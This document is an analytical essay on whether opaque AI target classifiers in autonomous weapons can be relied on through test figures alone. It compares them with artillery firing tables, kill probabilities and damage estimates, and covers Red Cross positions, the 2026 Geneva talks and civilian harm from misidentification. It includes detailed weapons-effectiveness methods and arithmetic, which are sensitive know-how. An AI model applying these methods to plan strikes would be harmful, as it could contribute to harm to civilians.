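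Opacity also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, knowledge of a consequence generally means awareness that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A user who could not have foreseen a failure lacks that knowledge, and Kwik and van Engers fear that ignorance of the software would protect both users and designers. Test figures make it harder to plead ignorance, but only of errors that the tests revealed. A commander who has read that a drone mistakes one school bus in ten for a target can hardly claim that an attack on a bus was unforeseeable, although awareness of a risk may still fall short of the court's standard.

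Engineers can investigate an opaque classifier's error without fully explaining how the classifier works if the weapon stored or transmitted its sensor data. They can rerun the classifier on the scene with grass in place of the mud, then without the trailer, and see which change corrects the answer. The result may be specific enough to warn other units, though it will not show what else the classifier has learned wrongly. Engineers cannot run these tests without a recording, so much of the difficulty of learning from errors could come from missing records rather than from opacity.

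Victims may also be owed an explanation that test figures can't provide. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty rule on weapon reviews, proposes making explicability a legal requirement. The group points out that some civilian rules on automated data processing require an explanation as part of the response to people it has harmed. The owner of a destroyed lorry cannot learn from a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent why the drone attacked that lorry.

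### Predicting the system and predicting the operation

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Arthur Holland Michel wrote that a system can be predictable even when its mission is not. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), which announced the study, noted that people in the debate had still not agreed on what "predictable" and "understandable" meant for such systems.

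A system is technically predictable if it responds to a given situation as people expect. It is operationally predictable if people can foresee what it will do on a mission, which also depends on what it encounters there. The tunnel-mapping drone that Wood discusses comes from Holland Michel, who used it as an example of a system that can be highly predictable technically but still unpredictable operationally. Holland Michel thinks all autonomous systems are operationally unpredictable to some degree, because people design them for situations that operators cannot anticipate.

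Wood replies that soldiers and fully determinate machines are unpredictable in the same sense. This is true of operations, since nobody can guarantee what any weapon will encounter, but it does not show that an opaque classifier is technically predictable. A trained classifier that has stopped learning is usually determinate too, because it always gives the same answer for the same picture. However, people usually cannot work out that answer without running the software.

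Wood acknowledges that soldiers are less predictable than determinate machines. But an officer can often guess what will confuse a soldier, because it would confuse the officer too. A soldier who is unsure whether a shape in the mud is a tank can also say so and explain why. Some classifiers report a confidence score, but a wrong answer can come with a high score.

Uncertainty about the mission multiplies uncertainty about the system. Suppose a commander expects between 10 and 40 buses in an area. In tests, the drone mistook 10% of buses for targets, but in this unfamiliar terrain the rate could be anywhere from 5% to 60%. The expected number of buses attacked by mistake then ranges from 0.5 to 24. A reconnaissance flight can narrow the estimate of how many buses there are, but to narrow the estimate of the error rate, the commander needs tests in similar terrain or some knowledge of what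 the classifier responds to.

When UNIDIR announced Holland Michel's later report on data problems in autonomous systems, it quoted him as saying that the ways these systems fail are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". That is too strong if it means that nobody can forecast how often they will fail. Gunners can plan for one shell in twenty to be a dud without knowing which ones will be. Such a forecast becomes unreliable when conditions change in a way that affects the failure rate, and with an opaque classifier people may not know which changes do that. Wood's reply does not refute this part of the unpredictability argument.

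### The Red Cross position and the Geneva talks

Since 2015, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has urged states to agree on limits to autonomous weapons. In its *Position on autonomous weapon systems*, the ICRC (2022) recommends a ban on those "designed or used" in such a way that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. Its main reason is that such weapons may strike indiscriminately.

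Because the wording covers use as well as design, the same weapon might be acceptable in one place and banned in another. Kwik's slides similarly counter the statement that an AI system unable to distinguish is unlawful with the question of what happens if someone uses it in a desert. A classifier that confuses lorries with tanks may have quite predictable effects where there are no lorries.

The ICRC's earlier text requires an explanation of a weapon's effects, which a commander can partly give without understanding the software. For example, a commander could say that a drone hit a bus because it mistakes one in ten buses for armoured vehicles and there were buses in the area. In March 2026 the ICRC (2026) asked for a ban on unpredictable weapons whose "functioning and effects" people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The word "functioning" seems to extend the rule to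 how the software works. But the change from "and" to "or" may narrow the ban, because a weapon that "cannot be understood, predicted or explained" is most naturally one for which none of the three is possible. A classifier with well-tested error rates but no explanation might or might not be banned. Since both texts call the banned weapons "unpredictable", prediction seems to be the ICRC's main concern.

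Much also depends on how "sufficiently" is defined. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, remarks to a panel at an international Red Cross conference, Conroy (2024) said that what counts as predictable enough is probably subjective and varies with military objectives. Conroy also doubted that a focus on predictability would prevent the worst outcomes. In some of the most shocking cases of AI-enabled harm to civilians in current wars, people had planned the harm carefully and the software did exactly what they asked. These cases are a good reason for other rules too, but they do not make unpredictable weapons acceptable. Conroy also held that commanders must know enough about how *and why* a weapon works to take responsibility for it, which is more than Wood requires.

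In November 2026, a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva produced no new binding rule on weapons whose effects people cannot explain. States had been discussing autonomous weapons under this UN treaty for more than ten years. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The parties instead asked a group of government experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and postponed the decision on whether it would be binding.

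The dispute there resembled the one about precedent. Russia argued that existing law governs autonomous weapons. Most participating governments replied that states had not designed the laws of war for automated targeting decisions. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The ICRC said it regretted the outcome.

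### Disagreements that evidence can narrow

Much of the disagreement is about facts, and the history of older weapons is relevant to several of them. But evidence cannot settle whether a state owes the owner of a destroyed lorry an explanation, or how many extra mistakes it should accept to give engineers explanations.

First, firing tables are a weaker precedent for figures that come from testing alone if the tables depend heavily on physics, because gunners have then been relying on explanations that somebody else understood. The precedent is stronger if ballisticians mostly fitted the tables to test shots.

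People also disagree about how much the figures assume. A kill probability holds for a defined target in a reported position, and a classifier's error rates hold for a particular mix of scenes. Such assumptions are less dangerous if users know them and can check them when they use the weapon.

Test figures may not hold in war. Defenders of opaque classifiers can point out that armies have always used weapons that did worse in combat than in tests. That helps their case if commanders noticed the gap and adjusted, but much less if they kept trusting the figures while the weapons failed.

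A wrong test figure can do more harm when the same error repeats across many weapons. Ten shells scatter, but if ten copies of a classifier are given the same image of a bus, they will all make the same mistake. If small changes in angle or light usually change the classifier's output, its errors may be more scattered, like the shells. Otherwise, one weakness could send a whole fleet of drones after the same kind of civilian vehicle.

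Finally, commanders of older weapons often had more than the figures to rely on. Gunners could fire on a known point to find the day's corrections, and an observer could watch the shells land and tell them to adjust. If the figures were safe to use only because of these checks, an army that cites artillery as a precedent needs equivalent checks for a drone that selects its target unobserved.

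## How a firing table is made from test shots and physics

Firing tables have an entry for every 100 m of range, along with corrections for winds and latitudes in which nobody fired a test shot. A gunner can therefore use them for a target at an untried range or in a stronger wind than the testers met, which a mere record of past shots would not allow. How ballisticians work out those entries affects whether artillery is a precedent for relying on test results alone.

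*The Production of Firing Tables for Cannon Artillery* (Dickinson, 1967) describes how the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories made firing tables, from start to finish. The laboratories wanted the tables to let gunners hit a target with their first round. Dickinson conceded that gunners seldom did so except by coincidence, and that they could hit with the third or fourth round using an observer's corrections.

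### Before the main tests

A howitzer crew changes the range partly by tilting the barrel and partly by changing the amount of propellant, which comes in fixed quantities called charges. A typical howitzer has seven. Before the ammunition is final, ballisticians use physics to calculate how far the shell would fly at various muzzle velocities (the speed at which it leaves the barrel), and choose charge sizes whose ranges overlap by about 10 per cent.

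They then compile a provisional table from whatever shots the developers have fired so far. Those shots had other purposes, so the table is only a best estimate, but the testers need it to aim the gun in the safety and service tests.

### The test shots

Dickinson's example of the firings for a final table uses the M108, a 105 mm howitzer, and a 33 lb (15 kg) high-explosive shell. The testers fire the following programme with each charge.

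| Barrel elevation | Rounds | What the testers vary |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 10 | Nothing |
| 15° | 20 | Half have propellant at 125 °F (52 °C) |
| 25° | 20 | Half have propellant at 0 °F (−18 °C) |
| 35° | 20 | Half have propellant at −40 °F (−40 °C) |
| 45° | 10 | Nothing |
| 55° | 20 | Half the shells weigh 32.5 lb and half 33.5 lb |
| 65° | 10 | Nothing |
| Steepest usable angle | 10 | Nothing |

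This comes to 120 rounds for each charge and 840 for all seven. The hot or cold rounds alternate with rounds at the standard 70 °F (21 °C), so a change in the wind halfway through affects both kinds alike. Apart from the aim and the charge, the testers deliberately vary only propellant temperature and shell weight. Lebegern reports that the proving grounds stopped firing when the wind exceeded a set speed, so they did not measure the effect of strong wind by firing in it. They also used professional gunners, weighed every shell and set the barrel with more precise instruments than those on the gun carriage.

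Weather balloons go up every hour, and ballisticians interpolate between two flights to estimate the wind, temperature and air density at the time of firing. The "measured" muzzle velocity also depends on a calculation. The crew magnetises each shell, and a clock records the time it takes to travel between two wire coils just in front of the gun. By then the air has begun to slow the shell, so ballisticians try different muzzle velocities in their equations until the calculated time between the coils matches the recorded time.

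Analysts group similar rounds in sets of ten and plot velocity against range to identify any round that does not fit. They discard it only if they find a good reason, such as the wrong charge or weight.

### An equation with an adjustable number

In 1967 the laboratories calculated a shell's flight as if the shell were a single point with no length or spin. Leaving out the sideways motion, which has a similar equation of its own, the calculation looks like this:

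du/dt = −(ρVK/C)(u − w) + a₁

dv/dt = −(ρVK/C)v − g + a₂

Here u is the shell's forward speed, v its upward speed and V its total speed. The air density is ρ, the wind along the line of fire is w, gravity is g, and a₁ and a₂ allow for the Earth's rotation. A computer starts at the muzzle, uses the equations to find the shell's speed and position a moment later, and repeats this until the shell reaches the ground.

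The other two quantities describe the shell. K is the drag coefficient, which depends on the shell's speed relative to the speed of sound. Ballisticians usually measure it in separate firings on an instrumented range. C is the ballistic coefficient, which expresses how well the shell keeps its speed. It is defined as the shell's weight divided by the square of its diameter, so it can be calculated by weighing and measuring the shell.

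Ballisticians use that value only as a first guess. They calculate the range for one group of test shots and compare it with the group's average measured range. They raise C by a sixteenth if the calculated range is too short, or lower it by a sixteenth if the range is too long, and keep adjusting C until the two ranges agree. After doing this for every group, they choose a single value of C for all elevations up to 45° by minimizing the squares of the remaining range errors.

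Above 45°, a single value of C no longer works. Near the top of a steep trajectory, a real shell tilts away from its direction of flight, which increases the drag. The equations treat the shell as a point, which cannot tilt, so ballisticians account for the extra drag by lowering C along a fitted curve. C is therefore partly a physical property of the shell and partly a correction for what the equations leave out.

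A fuller model that included the shell's spin and tilt already existed, but it needed about four seconds of computer time for every second of flight. Dickinson estimated that a howitzer table required about 200,000 trajectories averaging 50 seconds each. The fuller model would have taken about 10,000 hours to compute them, or more than a year of continuous running, compared with about 20 hours for the point model. The point model's path matched the real one at both ends, though not all the way between them, and this was accurate enough for artillery tables at the time.

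### From 840 shots to 200,000 trajectories

The calculated trajectories outnumber the test shots by more than 200 to one because the table covers so many targets. With its largest charge, the howitzer reaches about 11,500 m. Ballisticians calculate the barrel elevation for every 100 m of range at each of 15 target heights, from 400 m below the gun to 1,000 m above it. This gives up to 115 × 15 = 1,725 targets for shots with the barrel below 45° alone, and the computer finds the elevation for each by trial and error.

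The sample pages that Dickinson reproduces show wide gaps between test shots. With the largest charge, an elevation of 15° gives a range of about 6,900 m, and 25° gives about 9,400 m. The testers fired no shots between those elevations, but the table has about 25 rows there. Those rows are calculated from the equations, using a value of C that fits the test shots on either side.

The wind corrections rely even more on calculation. The computer finds the elevation needed in a wind of 50 knots, works out the change in range, and divides by 50 to get the correction for one knot. The table also lists corrections for the Earth's rotation at latitudes from the equator to 70°. A gunner on the equator who fires due east at a target 10,000 m away subtracts 30 m from the range, a correction calculated without test shots there.

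The equations alone can't predict the effect of propellant temperature, because they start when the shell leaves the barrel and don't describe how propellant burns. Ballisticians instead fit a curve to the velocities measured at the test temperatures and use it to estimate the velocity at other temperatures. The sample table lists a loss of 7.7 m/s at 0 °F. Ballisticians then use the equations to calculate the resulting loss of range.

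By comparison, the gunner's part is simple, requiring only arithmetic and looking up numbers in the table. Suppose a crew wants to hit a target at 10,000 m with a steep shot, perhaps to clear a hill. The table gives an elevation of 1,057 mils, which is about 59°. (There are 6,400 mils in a circle, and one mil spans roughly a metre at a distance of 1,000 m.) There is a headwind of 10 knots, the air is 2 per cent denser than standard and the muzzle velocity is 3 m/s low. The table's corrections are 19.6 m for each knot, 41.5 m for each per cent and 17.3 m for each m/s, so the crew adds 196, 83 and 52 m to the range. It then looks up the elevation for 10,331 m, which is 1,027 mils.

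### How the table predicts scatter

Ballisticians use the same mixture of measurement and calculation for the range probable error. They trace it to small differences between rounds in muzzle velocity, in the angle at which the shell leaves the gun and in the ballistic coefficient:

PE_R² = PE_V²(ΔX/ΔV)² + PE_φ²(ΔX/Δφ)² + PE_C²(ΔX/ΔC)²

PE_V, PE_φ and PE_C are the probable errors in velocity, angle and ballistic coefficient. The formula multiplies each error by its effect on range. For example, ΔX/ΔV is how many metres the range changes for each m/s change in velocity. The formula then adds the squares because the three errors are independent and often partly cancel.

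For the steep shot at 10,000 m, the sample table gives a range probable error of 19 m. Range changes by about 17 m for each m/s of velocity and 12 m for each mil of elevation. Density and the ballistic coefficient C appear in the equations of motion only as the ratio ρ/C, so a 1 per cent change in either has about the same effect on range, here some 42 m. The sample pages do not give the underlying errors in velocity, elevation and C, so the values in the second column below are assumptions.

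| Source of error | Assumed probable error | Effect on range | Contribution | Contribution squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle velocity | 0.8 m/s | 17 m per m/s | 13.6 m | 185 |
| Departure angle | 0.3 mil | 12 m per mil | 3.6 m | 13 |
| Ballistic coefficient | 0.3 per cent | 42 m per per cent | 12.6 m | 159 |
| All three | | | 18.9 m | 357 |

Other assumptions would also produce 19 m, but these three also work for a steep shot at 11,000 m, where the effects on range are somewhat different. For that shot the formula gives 20.3 m, and the printed figure is 20 m. Ballisticians can predict the scatter at ranges where nobody has fired by estimating three errors for each charge and calculating how much each one contributes at every range.

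Under the formula, halving the velocity error in the example would reduce the probable error from 19 m to 15 m, while halving the angle error would barely change it. British Artillery in World War 2, a history website, also describes variation in muzzle velocity as the main cause of spread between rounds, and attributes most of that variation to how factories make the ammunition and how crews store and load it.

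With a probable error of 19 m, 50 per cent of the shells land within 19 m either side of the group's centre, 82 per cent within 38 m and 96 per cent within 57 m. These shares come from the normal distribution, in which one probable error is 0.6745 standard deviations. The U.S. Army and U.S. Marine Corps manual rounds the share within four probable errors, here 76 m, up to 100 per cent, but in a normal distribution about seven shells in 1,000 land further away.

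The measurements behind these zones are rough. If ten shells have a measured probable error of 19 m, the true value could easily lie between 13 and 35 m. Ballisticians get steadier estimates by combining all the groups fired with one charge. They also calculate each group's scatter in two ways, from the rounds' distances to the group's average and from the differences between successive rounds, and prefer the smaller result. Using successive rounds filters out a slow change in the wind, but always taking the smaller of two uncertain estimates tends to make the gun look a little more consistent than it is.

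The formula sometimes gives impossible results. When ballisticians subtract the scatter caused by velocity errors from the scatter they measured, the answer can be negative, which would mean that velocity errors alone caused more scatter than was measured. Dickinson explains that they then replace the negative number with zero. If the fit still produces a negative square for one of the other two errors, they switch to a method that forces both to be positive. Lebegern warns users that a fitted formula does not reproduce the measurements exactly, and that the differences are very often large for probable errors.

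Even where the zones are right, fewer shells land near the target if the correction for the day is slightly wrong. Matts and McCoy (1970), in *A Graphical Firing Table Model*, calculated the effect for crews using a slide-rule version of the table. They tried 50 combinations of weather and muzzle velocity on three types of gun, and assumed a probable error of 0.3 per cent of the range throughout. Crews who worked out the correction at one range and applied the same percentage at every other range would land 35 per cent of their shells within one probable error of the target, instead of the 50 per cent an exact correction would give. Crews who worked it out at two ranges and interpolated would land 48 per cent.

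### Shells that burst in the air

For some tasks, gunners set a time fuze to burst the shell above the ground. The timing error has two sources, variation in the shell's flight time and variation in the fuze's clock:

PE_TB² = PE_T² + PE_F²

For the steep shot at 10,000 m, the sample table gives a probable error of 0.26 seconds in the time of burst. The shell is falling at 305 m/s at an angle of about 67° when it bursts, so in 0.26 seconds it moves about 31 m forward and 73 m down. This closely matches the table's probable errors of 31 m in the range of the burst and 72 m in its height. A flatter shot at the same range has a timing error of 0.16 seconds, which produces errors of 37 m in range and 27 m in height. The flatter shot is therefore much better when a crew needs the shell to burst at a particular height.

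Some of the rules used to make firing tables come from data alone. Ballisticians exhaustively studied one common fuze, the M520, and found that its correct setting depended on the flight time and the shell's spin, but not on the type of shell. They fitted a formula to the results and used it in later tables.

### What the fitted curves conceal

The ballisticians knew that their calculated flight times were too short, which Dickinson attributed to the "fallibility" of the point model. They had adjusted C to match where the shells landed, which corrected the ranges but not the flight times. They therefore measured the difference in the test shots, fitted several curves to it and added the best one to the calculated times. In the steep shot, an error of a tenth of a second in flight time would shift the height of the burst by 28 m.

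Ballisticians used two values of C for the same steep shot, so C was not purely a property of the shell. The fitted value made the calculated shell land in the right place, but the constant value they used for lower elevations gave a more accurate height for the top of its path. They needed that height to choose the right line of the weather report, so they calculated it separately.

For drift, the sideways movement that a shell's spin causes, they tried several formulas and kept one that had a small error and gave a "physically logical" curve. They used physics to rule out curves that passed close to the test points but made no physical sense between them.

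It is less clear how much these simplifications matter to a gunner. Some users in the 1970s fired a few rounds, corrected the results for weather and muzzle velocity, and blamed the table for any remaining difference. Lebegern objected that nobody could separate a fault in the table from the other unknown errors with only a few rounds. The laboratory could do so only by analysing many firings over many years, and it issued a new table soon after finding a fault. Lebegern thought the table's error was generally among the smallest a gunner faced, but he worked for the laboratory that made the tables and so was not disinterested.

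A later estimate from the same laboratory is less favorable. *Artillery Accuracy* (Matts and Ellis, 1990) lists the errors for a 155 mm howitzer that fires at a target 15 km away without first correcting its aim. The standard deviation in range was 34 m from ordinary scatter and 49 m from aerodynamic variation and imperfect model fitting combined. Only the weather contributed more, at 84 m if the weather report was two hours old. Smaller errors in velocity and gun position brought the total to 108 m.

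The 49 m error includes more than mistakes in a printed table, so it does not directly contradict Lebegern. But it shows that ballistic error could be larger than the scatter printed in the table. Shells fired at the same settings share this error, so firing more of them does not reduce it. Weather remains the larger source of error, which Matts and Ellis estimated at 341 m for a crew with no weather report.

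### Tables before and after the computer

Gunners had tables long before anyone could calculate air resistance. British Artillery in World War 2's *Ballistics & Data* mentions one that William Eldred, a master gunner, produced at Dover Castle in 1613. Such tables related the elevation and the amount of powder to the range. They somewhat support the view that armies have used weapons without a theory of how they work, although they were meant to do much less than modern tables.

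British tables were still sparse in 1914. During the First World War, gunners increasingly fired at targets they had located on a map, and from 1915 the tables began to include corrections for conditions such as wind, air pressure and temperature. Gunners depended on these corrections when nobody was watching the target, because they couldn't use where one shell landed to adjust the next shot. American coastal gunners had similar aids. *Firing Tables for 12-Inch S. C. Gun, Model of 1895* contains a wind chart, a density formula, a chart relating powder temperature to muzzle velocity and a table of probability factors.

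Into the 1950s, the British table makers worked without computers but followed much the same steps as Dickinson's colleagues. They fired shells at several elevations, measured the weather and the muzzle velocity, and adjusted an estimated ballistic coefficient until it fitted the results. They then plotted the coefficient against elevation, drew very large graphs and read off the figures for every 100 yards.

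Electronic computers were first used for the arithmetic and later made better models practical. By 1967 Dickinson's laboratory was preparing to replace the point model with a modified version that adds the effect of the shell's tilt without following every wobble. According to British Artillery in World War 2, computers eventually became small enough for armies to run such models in the field. The full model, with spin and tilt, is used mainly for ammunition design and rockets, because it is hardly more accurate for guns and needs starting data that are hard to get.

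The makers of some handheld calculators of the 1970s and 1980s fitted polynomials to the figures in the printed tables, so a crew could get an answer from a device that contained no equations of motion. The calculators could be trusted only because people had used those equations to calculate the printed figures.

### Who needs the physics

Gunners can get their aiming data without understanding ballistics. The Canadian Chief of the Defence Staff's *Field Artillery, Volume 6, Ballistics and Ammunition* (1992) acknowledges that crews can do this by filling in a form, which it calls a "rather mechanical process". It explains ballistics for those who want to understand what they are doing.

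The laboratory could not have made the table without the equations. Testing low, standard and high values of muzzle velocity, wind, air temperature, air density and shell weight would mean covering 243 combinations. Firing ten rounds for each combination, at each of eight elevations and with each of seven charges, would take 136,080 shells instead of 840, and would still leave the elevations in between untested. With the equations, ballisticians could calculate the effect of each condition separately, and the crew could add the effects together.

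Artillery is therefore a good precedent for letting soldiers use figures they could not derive themselves. The precedent is weaker if nobody in the army could derive them, because the organisation that issued the firing table had reasons to expect it to hold in places where nobody had tested the gun. Expecting the same of an opaque classifier requires other grounds, and whether testers can supply them depends on how regularly the classifier's errors change with the scene.

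Defenders of opaque classifiers can fairly reply that the laboratory's understanding was also incomplete. It used a model it knew to be false in some respects, fitted a curve to the effect of propellant temperature because its equations did not cover burning, and adjusted C until the computed results matched the test shots. If states accepted weapons with that level of understanding, they cannot now insist on a complete explanation of classifiers.

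But the ballisticians could state the limits of their ignorance. They knew that the point model would go wrong at steep angles and why, and they had measured its error in flight time. They could also calculate how far an error in C would move the shell. In the steep shot at 10,000 m, a 1 per cent error moves it by about 42 m. Engineers generally have no comparable equation for an opaque classifier.

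## What kill probabilities and damage estimates take for granted

A firing table predicts where a shell will land, but staff need a kill probability to forecast its effect there. This probability combines the weapon's delivery accuracy and reliability, its warhead's effects and the target's vulnerability. Analysts produce it much as ballisticians produce a firing table, by testing some cases and calculating the rest.

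### From fragments to a kill probability

Analysts first define what counts as a kill. They list the parts of the target whose loss would cause a kill, and measure how much area each part presents to an incoming fragment. They multiply that area by the chance that a hit disables the part to get the part's vulnerable area. *Historical Perspectives on Vulnerability/Lethality Analysis* (Klopcic and Reed, 1999) gathers the recollections of people who developed this method for the US armed forces, starting in the 1940s with firings at surplus warplanes.

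The chance that a hit disables a part can itself be a product of several chances. For a fuel tank to burn, a fragment has to penetrate it, fuel has to leak out and ignite, and the fire has to spread. If the chances of these four steps are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, about one hit in nine starts a serious fire.

During the Vietnam War, North Vietnam was moving its supplies south by road, so the laboratory that made the US Army's firing tables needed figures for lorries. It obtained about 300 old American lorries of the same design generation as the Soviet ones North Vietnam was using. In tests, a lorry stopped at once if its ignition system was wrecked, after 10 to 15 minutes if it had lost its oil, and after 25 to 30 minutes if it had lost its coolant. These times are the laboratory's, but the areas and chances in this example are invented.

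| Part of the lorry | Area facing the fragments | Chance that a hit disables it | Vulnerable area | Time until the lorry stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition system | 0.2 m² | 0.5 | 0.10 m² | None |
| Lubrication system | 0.4 m² | 0.5 | 0.20 m² | 10–15 minutes |
| Cooling system | 0.6 m² | 0.7 | 0.42 m² | 25–30 minutes |

If the side of the lorry measures 12 m², a fragment that strikes it at random has a 0.72/12 = 6 per cent chance of stopping it within half an hour. Ten such hits have a 46 per cent chance. That falls to 22 per cent if the commander needs the lorry to stop within 15 minutes, because damage to the cooling system no longer counts, and to 8 per cent if it must stop immediately. Each figure is a correct kill probability for its own time limit.

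The early figures for tanks were less precisely defined. Davidson Hardison, who joined the laboratory in 1952, recalled that damage assessors scored each tank's loss of mobility and firepower after a test shot. People called the scores kill probabilities, but they were averages of lost function, so a score of 0.5 might mean that half the tanks could not move or that every tank lost half its mobility. Hardison thought the scores "both ill-conceived and ill-defined".

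Analysts calculate a single-shot kill probability by multiplying the chance of a kill at each distance from the target by the chance that the weapon lands at that distance, then adding the results. Suppose a missile with a circular error probable (CEP) of 10 m has a 0.9 chance of destroying its target from within 10 m, 0.4 from between 10 and 20 m, and none from further away. Half the missiles land within 10 m and about 44 per cent land between 10 and 20 m, so the chance of a kill is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.44 × 0.4 = 0.63. If one fuze in ten fails, the single-shot kill probability is 0.56.

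### The munitions manuals

In the 1960s the American armed services published their own figures, which had gaps and errors. A charter of December 1968 required the Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness to reconcile the data on non-nuclear weapons used by aircraft against surface targets (Thompson, *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness*, 2002). The group's Joint Munitions Effectiveness Manuals gave planners one approved set of data. The U.S. Air Force's *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Publications* (1996) sets out who prepares, distributes and uses the manuals under a 1986 agreement between the services and the Defense Intelligence Agency.

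In 2002, producing the data took about two years, and military commands had identified about 660 targets for the process. Intelligence staff collected information on how each target was built, and modellers turned it into a geometric model. Engineers worked out which combinations of broken parts amounted to a kill. Computer programs then calculated a particular weapon's effect on the model, and a final program added delivery errors.

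Thompson warned that the manuals were only as credible as these models, and that testing the models was expensive, complex and slow. According to the preface to Klopcic and Reed's collection, by 1990 live firings at several types of military equipment had produced results that differed significantly from the models'.

The manuals have since become software. In its latest review, DOT&E describes a program that estimates the aimpoint, the delivery conditions and the number of weapons needed for the effect the commander wants. A connected program measures the target's coordinates. Testers keep adding to the underlying data. In fiscal year 2025 they ran more than 60 experiments on the debris that projectiles throw out behind armour, and fired fragments into bundles of wiring to learn how much damage disables them. The programme also collects records of real strikes to check its predictions.

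Commanders who use kill probabilities and damage estimates rely on engineers who can explain, part by part, why a weapon should destroy a target. Their explanation assumes that the target is what the staff think it is.

### The probability that comes from intelligence

Four things must be true for an attack to destroy a lawful target. The object at the aimpoint must be a lawful target (L), the weapon must arrive close enough (A), it must function (F), and it must do the defined damage (K). The probability of all four is:

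P(L, A, F, K) = P(L) × P(A | L) × P(F | L, A) × P(K | L, A, F)

The vertical bar means "given that". Testers and modellers can supply the last three terms, which multiply to 0.56 for the missile above, but not P(L), because test firings cannot show whether a particular building is a headquarters or a clinic. That judgement depends on photographs, intercepted messages, informants and the date of the last check. Roland Bernier, one of Klopcic and Reed's contributors, wrote that most analyses of this kind "presume detection and hit of the target".

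The process that Thompson describes starts with intelligence, which analysts need to find out how thick the armour is on a type of tank and where its fuel is stored. A commander cannot learn from this intelligence whether the object behind a particular hedge is one of those tanks.

P(L) also differs in kind from the other terms. A fuze reliability of 0.9 is a frequency that testers can check by firing more fuzes, whereas a 0.9 chance that a building is a headquarters is usually an analyst's degree of confidence about that one building.

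A better weapon does not make up for a low P(L), because it also raises the chance of destroying a civilian building by mistake. If staff are only 60 per cent sure that a building is a lawful target, the missile has a 34 per cent chance of destroying a lawful target. If civilian buildings are equally fragile, it also has a 23 per cent chance of destroying one by mistake. Halving the CEP to 5 m raises these figures to 47 and 31 per cent. The risk to civilian objects may be higher still, because many are easier to destroy than the military objects for which analysts calculated the kill probability. For example, a warhead with a 50 per cent chance of disabling a tank will almost always wreck a bus.

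### What damage estimates cover

Damage estimates begin at the same point. The US software uses tables of effect radii, the distances within which a given weapon is likely to cause harm. According to DOT&E, tests in fiscal year 2025 supported the software's predictions of building debris, craters, thrown soil, ground shock and blast. Testers exploded munitions deep in the ground and beneath a two-storey building to find out how much of each explosion the earth or the structure contained. They also delivered a first model of brain injury from large blasts, to help judge the risk to friendly troops, and planned to validate it the following year. Two years before these tests, DOT&E had reported that the margins of error in the radius tables had shrunk.

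All of these are physical effects of an explosion at a chosen place. To forecast casualties from them, staff multiply the number of people at each distance by their chance of being killed or injured, and add up the results. If 12 people live in a house near the target and each has a 10 per cent chance of harm, the estimate is 1.2 casualties. The 10 per cent comes from the physical effects, but someone has to watch the house or guess from its size to get the 12, and the number of people inside may change with the time of day.

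That sum excludes the people inside the target, because staff have classed them as enemy. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the building is a hostel with 60 civilians in it, of whom the attack would kill or injure 48. This possibility adds 0.05 × 48 = 2.4 people to the expected harm, raising it from 1.2 to 3.6. The estimate therefore omitted two thirds of the expected harm, even though every radius in the table was right and the staff were 95 per cent sure of their target.

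Blast estimates also cover little of the harm that spreads through a town later, for instance when an attack cuts off the water supply. CNA (2018), an American organisation that analyses military operations, recommended using AI to anticipate such effects better. Explosives stored in the target can cause a second explosion, which staff can allow for only if they know what is in the building.

### Civilian harm from mistaken identity

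Misidentification is too common for estimates to ignore safely. CNA found that it caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In these cases, the forces aimed at civilians they mistook for fighters, whereas collateral damage usually means harm to people near a valid target.

On 15 May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province watched four people digging and moving rocks on the next ridge. Attackers had fired on the post every day for a week, so the soldiers expected another attack. None of the four wore a headscarf, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. The commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four other children. They had been cutting grass with sickles and had used their headscarves to carry it.

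Watching a target for longer does not always help. In Uruzgan province in February 2010, a Predator drone crew followed a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. Analysts watching the video noticed children, but their report did not reach the troops who decided on the attack. Helicopters fired missiles at the convoy, and there were 23 civilian casualties. There is no indication in the account that the missiles performed worse than their published figures.

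The figure of about one half is a share of the casualties, so it does not measure how often soldiers who looked at a civilian mistook them for a fighter. Comparing it with a classifier's false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would not show which is safer. The figure also comes from a war against fighters without uniforms. CNA notes that telling soldiers from civilians was easier against the Iraqi army in 2003, although friendly fire still accounted for 17 per cent of American casualties in that campaign.

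Better intelligence reduced the harm to civilians. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan gave more attention to learning what normal civilian activity looked like in an area before an operation. It also placed troops and snipers so that they would need heavy weapons less. The force improved P(L) in this way without changing the figures for its weapons. Civilian casualties from its operations fell over time, and CNA found no apparent harm to the missions.

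### What the Minab reports establish

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles struck a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter post relaying a Bloomberg investigation, identifies the missiles as two American Tomahawks and reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Σγούρδου (2026), relaying CNN for HuffPost Greece, instead reports 168 dead schoolgirls and adds that US military staff ignored warnings about old information in the target database.

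凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report on the American coverage, gives the fullest account of the cause. The US military had listed the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system not connected to the main intelligence database.

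Some staff at US Central Command reportedly expected Maven, Palantir's AI-supported intelligence platform, to flag outdated or inconsistent records. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. If both accounts are right, the staff relied on a check that nobody had agreed to provide.

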